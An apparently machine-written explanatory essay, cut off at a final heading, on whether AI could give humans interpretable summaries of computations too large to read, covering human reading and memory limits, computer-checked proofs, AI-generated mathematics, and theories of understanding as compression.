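# Whether an AI system could produce an interpretable summary of a computation too large for any human to read

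## What makes a computation too large to read

A computation is the series of steps by which a program or neural network turns an input into an output. Many of the computations that people now rely on are far too long for anyone to read. A chatbot performs billions of arithmetic operations for each word of its reply, and a large program can have half a million lines of code. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this problem worse, but it may also help solve it, because an AI system can process much more material than a person can and might be able to produce a summary that a person could follow. Whether this is possible depends partly on how far information can be compressed, which is a mathematical question, and partly on what human readers can take in.

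A program is a list of instructions for a computer, usually written as lines of text. Its trace is the full record of the steps the computer takes in one run. A trace can be far longer than its program, since an instruction to repeat something a billion times fits on one line but takes a billion steps to carry out. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as documents or photographs, in a form a computer can process.

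A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A procedure called training sets these numbers, starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the network performs well on a dataset. The network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them with its own parameters and produces a new list. The list at any one layer is called an activation. A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes a reply by predicting one token at a time.

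Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. Students can learn to follow the code in a university course, but the course is of little help in understanding what the network has learned about objects, which is stored in the weights.

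A person trying to follow a computation may run out of time, be unable to hold enough of it in mind at once, or lack the concepts to describe it. A computation can be small enough to avoid one of these problems and still be unreadable because of another.

### Time

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pools 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and anyone who reads faster than 1,000 misses much of the meaning. At the average speed, a person who read for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years would read about 1.1 billion words.

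The datasets behind language models are thousands of times larger. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), Alibaba Cloud trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages. Even at three tokens per word, a high average for English, that would be 12 trillion words, or more than 10,000 working lives of reading. A faster reader, at 300 words a minute, would still need over 8,000 lives.

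The trace of a language model is too long for a person to read, even for a very short run. To produce a token, an ordinary model uses each of its parameters about once, in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations per token. Someone who checked one operation every second, without sleeping, would need more than 4,400 years to follow a single token and about 1.8 million years to follow a reply of 400 tokens. Some models skip most of their parameters at each step. One version of Qwen3 uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token, so following one token would take about 210 years.

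Reading the parameters would be quicker, but still infeasible. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a person who read English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits (binary digits, each a 0 or a 1) a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards, comes to 56 billion bits even if its developers round each parameter to 8 bits, so reading it would take 14 years without a break.

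Programs that people write are much smaller. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript code, had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, before its creator used the AI model Claude to rewrite it in the programming language Rust, as he reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). At ten words per line, one person reading at the speed of ordinary prose could finish it in 47 working days.

Readers can also share the work. Fifty people could read Bun in a day, but each would have seen only a fiftieth of the program. To find out how the parts fit together, they would have to summarize their parts for one another.

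### Holding it in mind

A single reader who spent the two months on Bun would not be much better off, because by the last file they would have forgotten most of the first. The best-known work on this kind of limit is Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller reported that people can repeat back about seven items after hearing them once, and that the limit applies to the number of items and hardly at all to the amount of information in each. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word from a random list of 1,000 carries about 10. If memory held a fixed number of bits, someone who can recall seven digits should recall only two or three such words, but in the experiments people recalled about five. Miller called the units that count toward the limit chunks.

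Chunks can grow with practice. Miller describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith practiced translating groups of binary digits into single numbers, such as 101 into 5. Most people can repeat back about nine binary digits, but Smith learned to repeat about 40.

Later researchers have put the basic limit lower. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, concentrated on experiments in which people could not rehearse the items or group them into larger chunks, and arrived at an average of about four. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a study in which people recalled about three chunks, whatever their size, when they could not rehearse silently. Psychologists still disagree about what the limit consists of. As *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) explains, some think that memory has a fixed number of slots, and others that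 all items share one pool of resources, so each new item makes the rest less precise.

*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) may report the most relevant result for someone trying to follow a program. Oberauer asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more mistakes as the lists grew, but they usually gave another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not been there. They still remembered the words but had lost the temporary links that fixed which word belonged where.

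Following a program largely means keeping track of such links. One fault Sumner lists in Bun caused a crash when code reset a compression stream while another operation was still writing to it in the background. A reader who looks at the two operations separately may see nothing wrong with either. Bun had 1,448 source files, so there were more than a million pairs of files to check for such faults.

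The four-item memory limit comes from experiments that used unrelated items and lasted seconds. A programmer who has worked on a program for years can know more than four things about it, because they have built up large chunks and can keep notes. Even so, human long-term memory is small compared with a neural network. Suzuki and Wang cite the world record for reciting pi, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. Their 7-billion-parameter model is about 240,000 times larger.

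A summary could help with this problem in a way that extra reading time could not. A good summary would replace many items with a few, somewhat as Smith's numbers did. Each of his numbers stood for one exact group of binary digits, so he lost no information, but a summary short enough for a person to read will usually lose some.

### Missing concepts

A reader with unlimited time and a perfect memory could still fail to understand a computation because they lack the right concepts. Lillicrap and Kording point out that researchers can inspect every weight and operation of a neural network, and so in one sense already have a complete description of it, yet cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They suggest that researchers may be missing an "intermediate language" between the raw numbers and the network's behaviour. They set a demanding test for such a language, which is that a programmer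 should be able to use it to write a powerful network directly instead of training one.

No one can communicate the position of every atom in a room, but physicists can predict much of what a gas will do from a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the same approach would work for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells may each be different. Even if an AI system found suitable terms for describing a neural network, human readers would still have to learn them.

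### What a summary would have to do

The word "summary" can mean several things. Take a program that puts a million names in alphabetical order. One could report the input and output of a particular run. One could state the rule that the output contains the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. Or one could describe the steps: the program splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front names comes first alphabetically.

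A behavioural summary describes what a computation does in terms of its inputs and outputs, either for one run or as a general rule. A mechanistic summary describes the internal steps that lead from input to output. Each kind of summary fits in a sentence for the sorting program, but the program's trace could contain up to 19 million comparisons between names, which would take about seven months to follow at one a second.

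Two programs can share a behavioural summary but need different mechanistic ones. One program might sort a list of names by splitting it, while another searches the whole list for the earliest name, then searches what is left for the next, and continues until nothing remains, making about 500 billion comparisons. The behavioural summary is enough for someone who wants to know whether the names will come out in order, but someone who wants to know why the program has been running all night needs the mechanistic one. The distinction depends on what counts as the computation's output. Suzuki and Wang note that if one counts a system's internal states as part of its output, an account of those states is also an account of input and output.

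Sorting is an easy case, but size alone doesn't reliably predict which cases are easy. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, yet anyone can play it without losing by following three rules. Nobody knows of a compact set of rules that would do the same for the board game Go.

A useful summary of either kind must be short. It must also be faithful, meaning true of the computation and not merely plausible, and usable, meaning that a person can answer new questions with it. Finally, its reader must have grounds to believe it. A summary is interpretable if it is short enough, and its concepts familiar enough, for a person to use it in this way. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and one can judge it only against a stated set of questions. A completely faithful summary is enough to recover everything the computation would output on every input. Suzuki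 and Wang make this precise by requiring that a fixed program, given the summary and an input, be able to calculate the probability of each output to any desired accuracy. Without such a condition, a serial number would count as a completely faithful summary, because it also identifies a single system.

A description can meet some of the four demands without meeting the others. A network's code and weights describe it with complete faithfulness, but at great length. A description can also be short and complete but hard to use. "This program prints the digits of pi" leaves nothing out, but a reader who wants the billionth digit still has to do a long calculation. Suzuki and Wang therefore treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for an interpretable explanation.

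A summary can also be short, easy to use and wrong. Suppose the sorting program has a fault and drops every repeated name. A reader given only the summary "it puts the names in alphabetical order" could answer most questions about the program correctly, but would be wrong about how many people called John Smith were in the output.

Even a short, faithful and usable summary is worth little to a reader who cannot tell it from a false one. This is a minor problem with a sorting program, because anyone who suspects a fault can count the names before and after. It is a harder problem with summaries by language models, which sometimes confabulate, meaning they make specific claims that sound plausible but are false. A reader who asked for a summary because the original was too long to read cannot check such claims by reading the original.

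## Knowing that a result is right and understanding it

A reader who cannot go through a computation can sometimes have another computer check it. Mathematicians have done this with long proofs for decades, and some of the results are now about as certain as anything in mathematics. But a proof that no one can read does little to explain why its result is true. Similarly, a reader might have strong reasons to believe a summary and still not understand why the computation does what it does.

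### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that one could replace any arrangement on the list with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use the result to colour the original. A smallest map needing five colours therefore cannot exist. They wrote the first part of this argument by hand, but the second took more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

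The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to Appel and Haken's proof in a 1979 paper, *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He held that a proof must be convincing, meaning that it persuades a rational reader; formalizable, meaning that it relies only on logical relationships between concepts; and surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it. He thought Appel and Haken's argument was not surveyable, because they had filled a gap in it with the results of an experiment, namely running a program. Anyone who accepted the theorem, he argued, was therefore changing what "proof" meant. He asked whether his readers would believe a supercomputer that reported a contradiction in the basic rules of arithmetic, if its proof were so long that mathematicians could follow it only in the most general terms.

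Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Students can't follow many proofs, but nobody rejects the proofs for that reason. Other defenders of Appel and Haken's proof pointed out that mathematicians have always split problems into cases, and that this proof simply had a great many. Neil Tennant later suggested dividing the checking among many readers. That would help catch errors, but each reader would know only part of the proof.

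In 2005 Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, addressed the worry about faulty programs by using a proof assistant called Coq to check a simpler proof from the 1990s, which had 633 arrangements. In a proof assistant, a user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small component called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. Readers still have to trust the kernel, but it is much smaller than the programs that earlier readers had to trust. Gonthier's version made the theorem more certain, but the cases were no easier for a person to follow.

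### Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not from 1 to 7,825.

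The claim about 7,824 is easy to check, because a computer can test an example in a second. To prove the claim about 7,825, the team had to rule out every possible division. They wrote the problem as a logical formula with one true-or-false variable for each number's group. For each triple, they added one condition that the three numbers are not all in the first group and another that they are not all in the second. They then split the problem into a million subproblems, each fixing the groups of between 12 and 49 numbers, and used a program to show that every subproblem led to a contradiction. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processors.

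The program also wrote out its reasoning in a format that a separate program could check. This proof was almost 200 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. At Suzuki and Wang's rate of 4 billion bits a year, a person would need about 400,000 years to read the proof. Reading the certificate alone would take more than 130 years, and the reader would gain little from it. Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information".

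The theorem is a short and exact behavioural summary of this search, since it gives the result for every list of numbers. It does not explain why the search had to fail at 7,825. Heule and colleagues found part of an explanation by examining what all the valid divisions of the numbers up to 7,824 have in common. Because the two groups are interchangeable, the researchers first fixed the group of one number. Each of 2,304 numbers was then in the same group in every valid division. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are always in the other. The squares of each pair add up to the square of 7,825, so 7,825 cannot join either group.

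Anyone can check those sums in a minute with a calculator. But the explanation leaves open why those four numbers always fall that way, and the only answer so far is that a computer found no exceptions. Heule and colleagues ask whether a proof that people can read exists, or whether the huge list of cases is the best anyone can do.

### AI-written proofs

Appel and Haken, like Heule and colleagues, decided how to divide their problem into cases and had a computer check them. By 2026, AI models were writing whole arguments. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, announced a collection of results by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the collection had 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

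OpenAI published proofs of many of the results in Lean, a proof assistant that works on the same principle as Coq. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain errors. It had to withdraw three manuscripts the day after releasing them, and it revised 14 others. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs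 not checked in Lean.

Other mathematicians had trouble understanding the manuscripts. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not make sense of the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, Infobae reports. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These are individual reactions that journalists collected, and some others were warmer. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the day of the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics.

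OpenAI has treated understanding as a separate job that remains to be done. It promised clearer writing in future releases and said it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

A result that OpenAI had announced a month earlier shows how a readable proof can differ from a checked one. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, always remain well behaved. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that they can break down. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI released both a paper and a Lean version, which it presented as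 a formalisation of the paper's results.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they do not match. At one point, the written proof states a stronger inequality than the Lean code it cites, so the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. The theorem is probably correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But someone who studies the written proof to understand the checked one may be studying a different argument, which no computer has checked.

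### What understanding adds to knowledge

Philosophers have several accounts of what someone who has a checked proof may still lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Understanding* (2021) contrasts knowledge, which can consist of isolated facts, with understanding, which usually involves seeing how facts are connected. For example, someone can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing about why.

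Suppose a woman has the certificate for the Pythagorean triples theorem, and a reliable program has checked it. She also has a one-page explanation in plain words that describes the four numbers and the two sums. She knows the theorem is true, but how much does she understand?

The philosopher Stephen Grimm holds that understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another, well enough to anticipate how a change in one would affect the rest. The woman can anticipate the effects of some changes. She can tell that a list running to 8,000 would still have no valid division, because any division of the longer list contains a division of the shorter one. But she cannot tell whether 7,825 could join 625 and 7,800 if someone dropped the rule that those three numbers cannot all be in the same group. 7,825 belongs to seven triples in the list up to that point, and her gloss covers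 only two of them, so one of the other five might still rule it out.

Alison Hills describes understanding as a kind of "cognitive control". A person might believe, on someone else's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but barely grasp how the second claim supports the first. To understand the connection, they must be able to reason with it. The woman with the gloss has this control over the last step, since she can work out both sums and see for herself that 7,825 cannot be placed. But if a friend asked why the four numbers are always placed as they are, she could only repeat that they are.

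She may still feel that she understands it. Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people are often badly wrong about things they think they understand, such as how a helicopter takes off. De Regt judges understanding by what a person can do. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of an unfamiliar one. A comparable test for the woman would be to divide the numbers into three groups instead of two, and her gloss would not help her do that.

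Kareem Khalifa sees nothing special in such abilities. He holds that understanding why something is so requires only knowing a correct explanation of it. Critics reply that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why. Grimm thinks the critics require too much, since people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions without knowing any chemistry. If Khalifa is right, the woman understands part of the theorem as long as she knows that her gloss is true. Her certificate doesn't show that it is, because it establishes only that no valid division exists for 7,825, and it would have passed the same check if the gloss had named the wrong four numbers. The gloss makes a stronger claim, about where four particular numbers always fall, and for that she relies on a separate calculation.

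Philosophers would disagree about whether she could understand the theorem by luck. Duncan Pritchard describes someone whose house has burned down and who happens to consult the one accurate source among many misleading ones. He holds that this person understands why the house burned down without knowing why it did. By the same reasoning, a reader who happened to pick the only trustworthy model among many that confabulate could gain understanding from its summary. Khalifa would reject this conclusion because he holds understanding to the same standard as knowledge.

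Some philosophers think an explanation doesn't have to be true. Catherine Elgin gives the example of a paint sample slightly off the shade it represents, which still shows a customer what the colour is like. She thinks scientific idealizations work in a similar way. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the long-range forces between molecules. The woman's gloss might be that the rules tighten steadily as the list grows, until the last number can't go in either group. This is false, because Heule and colleagues found a valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 in which more than 1,500 of the numbers that occur in triples could go in either group. The gloss may still help a reader see why there is a limit, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know which numbers could go in either group.

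Michael Strevens argues that an idealization is harmless if the things it gets wrong make no difference to what it is meant to explain. The reader of a simplified summary would still need to know which parts are simplifications.

Some philosophers also doubt that a summary can pass on understanding at all. Linda Zagzebski argues that people have to grasp connections for themselves, and Hills argues that understanding is an ability, which one person can't simply hand to another. Grimm replies that if someone arrives late and says "traffic", the listener immediately understands why they are late. The listener must already have the right concepts, but anyone who has been on a busy road has them. The woman's gloss does the same for readers who know what a square number is. If Grimm is right, a summary can convey understanding as long as it uses concepts its readers already have or can learn.

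Even a very good summary would leave most of the proof hidden from her. In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element relevant to whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. The 200-terabyte proof is essentially opaque to every human being. But none of Grimm's, Hills's or Khalifa's accounts of understanding requires a person to know every step. The woman understands why 7,825 cannot be placed once the four numbers are in place, although the proof as a whole is opaque to her.

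### Whether checking is enough

One could argue that understanding doesn't matter as long as the checking is reliable. The philosopher Carl Hempel distrusted appeals to understanding because a poor explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it, while science needs claims that people can test objectively. Mathematicians often want checking first too. According to Infobae, Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have begun by announcing the manuscripts with Lean proofs. Checking can also be much faster than understanding. Formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, and mathematicians then spent weeks trying to follow it.

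This argument seems right for someone who wants the answer to one precise question. A person who only needs to know whether the numbers up to 7,825 have a valid division should trust the certificate and can ignore the gloss, which would only give them another chance to make a mistake.

Most readers want to use a summary to answer new questions, but a certificate establishes only the statement given to the checker. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof is correct, researchers in fields from biology to database management will want to know which of their problems computers can now solve faster, and they could not learn this from a certificate for the disproof. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could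 start working out what the result means.

A certificate also doesn't show where a proof's ideas came from. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, drew on ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. They discovered this by reading the nearly 250-page paper in detail.

Finally, someone has to make sure the computer is checking the right statement. Heule and colleagues used 19 lines of code to turn the Pythagorean triples problem into a logical formula, and a person can read those lines and compare them with the original question. This check is harder for questions about neural networks. Someone who wants to know how a network tells cats from dogs cannot state the question as a theorem for Lean to check, because nobody has written a formal definition of a cat.

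## Explanation as compression

Grimm and Hills describe understanding in terms of what a person can do, which makes it hard to measure. Many mathematicians and computer scientists prefer a simpler idea, that people understand something to the extent that they can describe it briefly without losing anything. The length of a description is also easy to measure. If this idea is right, a short and complete account of a huge computation would be enough to understand it, and an AI system good enough at compression might supply one.

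### Counting the bits

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a fixed language. A programming language is a natural choice because a computer can execute the description unambiguously. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) treats any program as a description of a string of symbols if it prints that string and then stops.

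The string 01 repeated a million times is two million bits long. The program `repeat 1000000 times: print "01"` prints the same string and is 32 characters long, or 256 bits at eight bits per character. Changing one digit of the program would make it print a string twice as long.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. The length depends on the programming language, but for any two languages it differs by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string, because a programmer can attach the same translator to any program. The difference hardly matters for long strings, though it can for short ones.

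A more serious drawback is that no program can find the shortest description of every string. Even recognising the shortest description can be hard. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language has the same output, and reports that proving an N-bit program elegant requires a mathematical theory of N bits. Statisticians therefore use more limited languages, in which they can calculate the length of the shortest description.

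Most things that people want to explain follow a rule only roughly. A two-part code therefore states the rule first and then whatever the rule leaves open. Its total length in bits is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the rule, or hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the length of the data once the rule is known.

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. Listing the flips takes 1,000 bits. A two-part code can be shorter. The first part gives the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits because it could be anything from 0 to 1,000. The second part records the flips, using short codes for heads, which are common, and long ones for tails. An outcome with probability p ideally takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.152 bits for a head and 3.32 for a tail. No single flip can have a code shorter than one bit, but encoding many flips together can come close to these averages. The 900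 heads take about 137 bits and the 100 tails about 332, so with the 10 bits for the count, the whole record takes about 479 bits instead of 1,000.

Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, favour a code that numbers all the sequences with the observed count of heads, then identifies the actual sequence by its number alone. This code would reduce the total for this coin to about 474 bits.

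If the coin had landed heads 500 times, stating that number would have taken 10 bits without shortening the description of the flips, so just listing the flips would have been better. The minimum description length principle generalises this by choosing the rule that minimises the combined length of the rule and the data described using it. As Grünwald explains, this guards against overly elaborate rules. A curve with enough bends can pass exactly through any set of measurements, but it takes many bits to describe, and it usually predicts new measurements badly because it fits the random errors in the old ones.

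The first 10 bits of the coin's description are much more useful to a reader than the other 469. Someone who knows only those 10 bits can guess heads for every flip and be right nine times out of ten. The rest record which flips came up tails, and hardly anyone would want to read them.

Counting the bits in a neural network is harder. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that one first has to round the parameters to some precision, and that the precision chosen affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code. Any figure for how much a network compresses its data therefore depends partly on that choice.

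### The thesis that comprehension is compression

In the same lecture, Chaitin said, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He thinks of a scientific theory as a program and the facts it explains as the program's output. He traces the idea to the philosopher Leibniz, who noticed in 1686 that one can always find an equation that fits a finite set of points, even points scattered at random. The mathematician Hermann Weyl went further in 1932, arguing that if laws can be as complicated as one likes, the concept of a law is empty, because some law will fit any set of facts.

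Chaitin applies this to programs. For any set of facts, some program just prints them, but it is as long as the facts and explains nothing. A real theory must be shorter, and Chaitin measures how well people understand the facts by how much shorter it is. This is a good argument that an explanation has to compress. Someone who hopes to learn from a compressed description also needs everything that compresses to be an explanation, and the argument does not show that.

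Some philosophers of science had reached a similar view without counting bits. *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) describes Michael Friedman's 1974 theory that a law explains other laws when it unifies them, reducing the number of laws that people must accept independently. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation cover both the orbits of planets and the fall of a stone. Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead of laws. He thought science advances understanding by deriving many conclusions from few patterns, which leaves people with fewer kinds of fact to accept without explanation.

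Kitcher recognised that this has a loophole. The single pattern "this is true, therefore this is true" yields every fact. A two-part code closes it, because anyone using that pattern would still have to write out every fact as a premise.

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld turned the idea into a definition of understanding. The object understood can be anything from an event to a theory. In a given context, one person understands it better than another to the extent that the first has "a representation/process pair that can generate more information" about it, of a kind useful in that context, from an accurate representation with a shorter description length. Some of that information must be about which information is relevant. The representation is what the person remembers, and the process is what they can do with it.

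Wilkenfeld illustrates this with a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step in the middle, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers much less of the text, perhaps only the rules of the system and the general strategy, but gets far more out of it because they can rebuild the rest.

### Whether all understanding compresses

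Wilkenfeld considers an objection based on his six-year-old daughter. When he tells her that he was late because a meeting ran long, she understands why he was late, yet she seems to have compressed nothing. She has learned one fact and can't work out anything more from it. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition only ranks people by how well they understand something. His wife, who has been stuck in meetings herself, can infer much more from the same sentence, such as how he probably felt, so she understands his lateness better. This seems right about his wife, but it leaves open what his daughter's understanding consists in, if she has any.

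*Compressing Graphs* recounts a thought experiment by Gardiner that raises another difficulty. Two robots know the same facts about a subject. One stores them as a list, and the other also stores explicit connections between them, something like hyperlinks. Gardiner argues that the second robot is better off. But the links take up space, so the better record could also be the longer one. A defender of compression could answer that the second robot can delete any fact it can work out from the others. That would save space overall only if the facts depended on one another closely enough.

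People can also understand things that they cannot put into words. A chess grandmaster may see at once that a position is bad without being able to state a principle that makes it so. Queloz and Beckmann argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* (draft, September 2026) that such people compress too, because someone who copes well with new cases cannot be relying only on a stored list of old ones. This is a plausible defence of the claim that understanding involves compression, but the compressed form may then exist only in someone's head, where nobody else can read it.

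### Whether all compression brings understanding

The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent about two decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler compressed these records into three laws. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it. Queloz and Beckmann ask readers to imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's tables in shorthand, abbreviating recurring terms, until they fit into a much shorter book. This also compresses the records, but nobody would learn anything new about the planets from the book.

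Only Kepler's version would help anyone work out where Venus will be next month, even if the stenographer's book were as long as Kepler's laws plus the details they leave open. So the difference cannot be just that Kepler saved more space.

A zip program raises the same problem, since it can shrink a novel without understanding the plot. Queloz and Beckmann argue that it still detects repeated strings and frequent symbols, and so in a limited sense predicts what comes next. They note that researchers have even used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data, although the results were noisy. The program finds patterns in how strings recur, just as the stenographer finds patterns in Brahe's notation. They conclude that compression always exploits some structure, and that one has to ask what the structure belongs to.

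Wilkenfeld accepts that some kinds of compression don't help understanding. If a proof happened to contain a run of similar symbols, a rule for that run would shorten the proof without making it clearer. He replies that his account is about people, who would hardly ever memorise a proof that way. That may be a fair defence of a theory of human understanding, but computers routinely compress things this way, so a machine's compressed description may be no clearer than the original.

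Wilkenfeld's account also has an odd consequence. Suppose 22 measurements lie close to a simple curve, with random errors. Someone could record the simple curve together with every error, or a much more complicated curve that fits the measurements closely. The complicated curve may be the shorter record. He accepts that it would then give a better understanding of those 22 measurements alone, while the simple curve would give a better understanding of their place in the wider world. People usually want the second kind of understanding, because they want to know what will happen next.

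### Compression as a by-product

Queloz and Beckmann base their own answer on prediction. They argue that understanding a domain means having a mental model of its relational structure, an internal representation of how its parts depend on one another. With such a model, one can predict things about the domain and need not store them separately. Kepler, for example, needed only a few observations of Venus to work out its position on later days. Compression therefore follows from understanding but is distinct from it, and they call it the "representational shadow" of the model.

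On this view, understanding gets deeper as the model gets shorter, more accurate and more widely applicable. Brahe had precise planetary positions but could not predict new ones. Kepler could, but he could not explain why the planets followed his laws. Newton's laws explained Kepler's and also made the movements of moons and comets predictable.

This also explains why the stenographer learned so little. Shorthand works because of regularities in the way Brahe wrote, so a model of those regularities might help with other texts in the same notation. It would be the right model for someone studying notation, but not for someone interested in planets.

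Queloz and Beckmann then ask why human understanding is so much more compressed than prediction requires. Part of the reason is that people have limited memories and need to be able to reason with their models. But a model small enough to remember can still be a collection of special cases. They think the pressure to find a few clear principles comes mainly from other people. Patients need to know whether to trust a doctor, and can rarely watch the doctor treat hundreds of others first, so they ask for an explanation. A doctor can demonstrate competence by giving a short, coherent one. Teachers have an even harder task, because they must pass on enough of the model for students to use it themselves.

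In their formula, a person forming a model M tries to minimise L(D|M) + λL(M), where D is future data and λ is the weight they give to simplicity. When λ is 1, this is the same sum as in the minimum description length principle. A physicist looking for a unifying law might set λ higher, and an ethnographer interested in the details of one culture might set it lower. The need to demonstrate and teach gives people a reason to keep L(M) small even when a more complicated model would predict better.

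A system that doesn't have to explain itself is under less pressure to be simple. Queloz and Beckmann expect a system trained only for predictive accuracy to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. They place many neural networks and large climate models in this category. Language models are an obvious case, since they learn by predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, has argued that a model could not reliably predict the culprit at the end of a detective story without some grasp of the facts, lies and motives that came before. If he is right, such a model may understand a great deal, but its training does not push it to store that understanding in a form people can read.

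Queloz and Beckmann argue for this expectation but offer no experiment to test it. Limited memory might explain more of the human preference for simplicity than they allow. Developers also train chatbots to give replies that people find helpful, which rewards clear explanations. But that training is based on what a model writes, so a model could learn to write clearly about a subject while its weights remained as hard to read as before.

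The argument leaves open whether someone could eventually put opaque understanding into readable form. Developers could train a second system to explain the first one to people, and reward it when those people learned something they could use. The second system would then have to demonstrate and teach, which the first never had to do. Its success would depend on how much of the first system's model could be simplified without making the model's predictions much less accurate.

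### Short but unreadable

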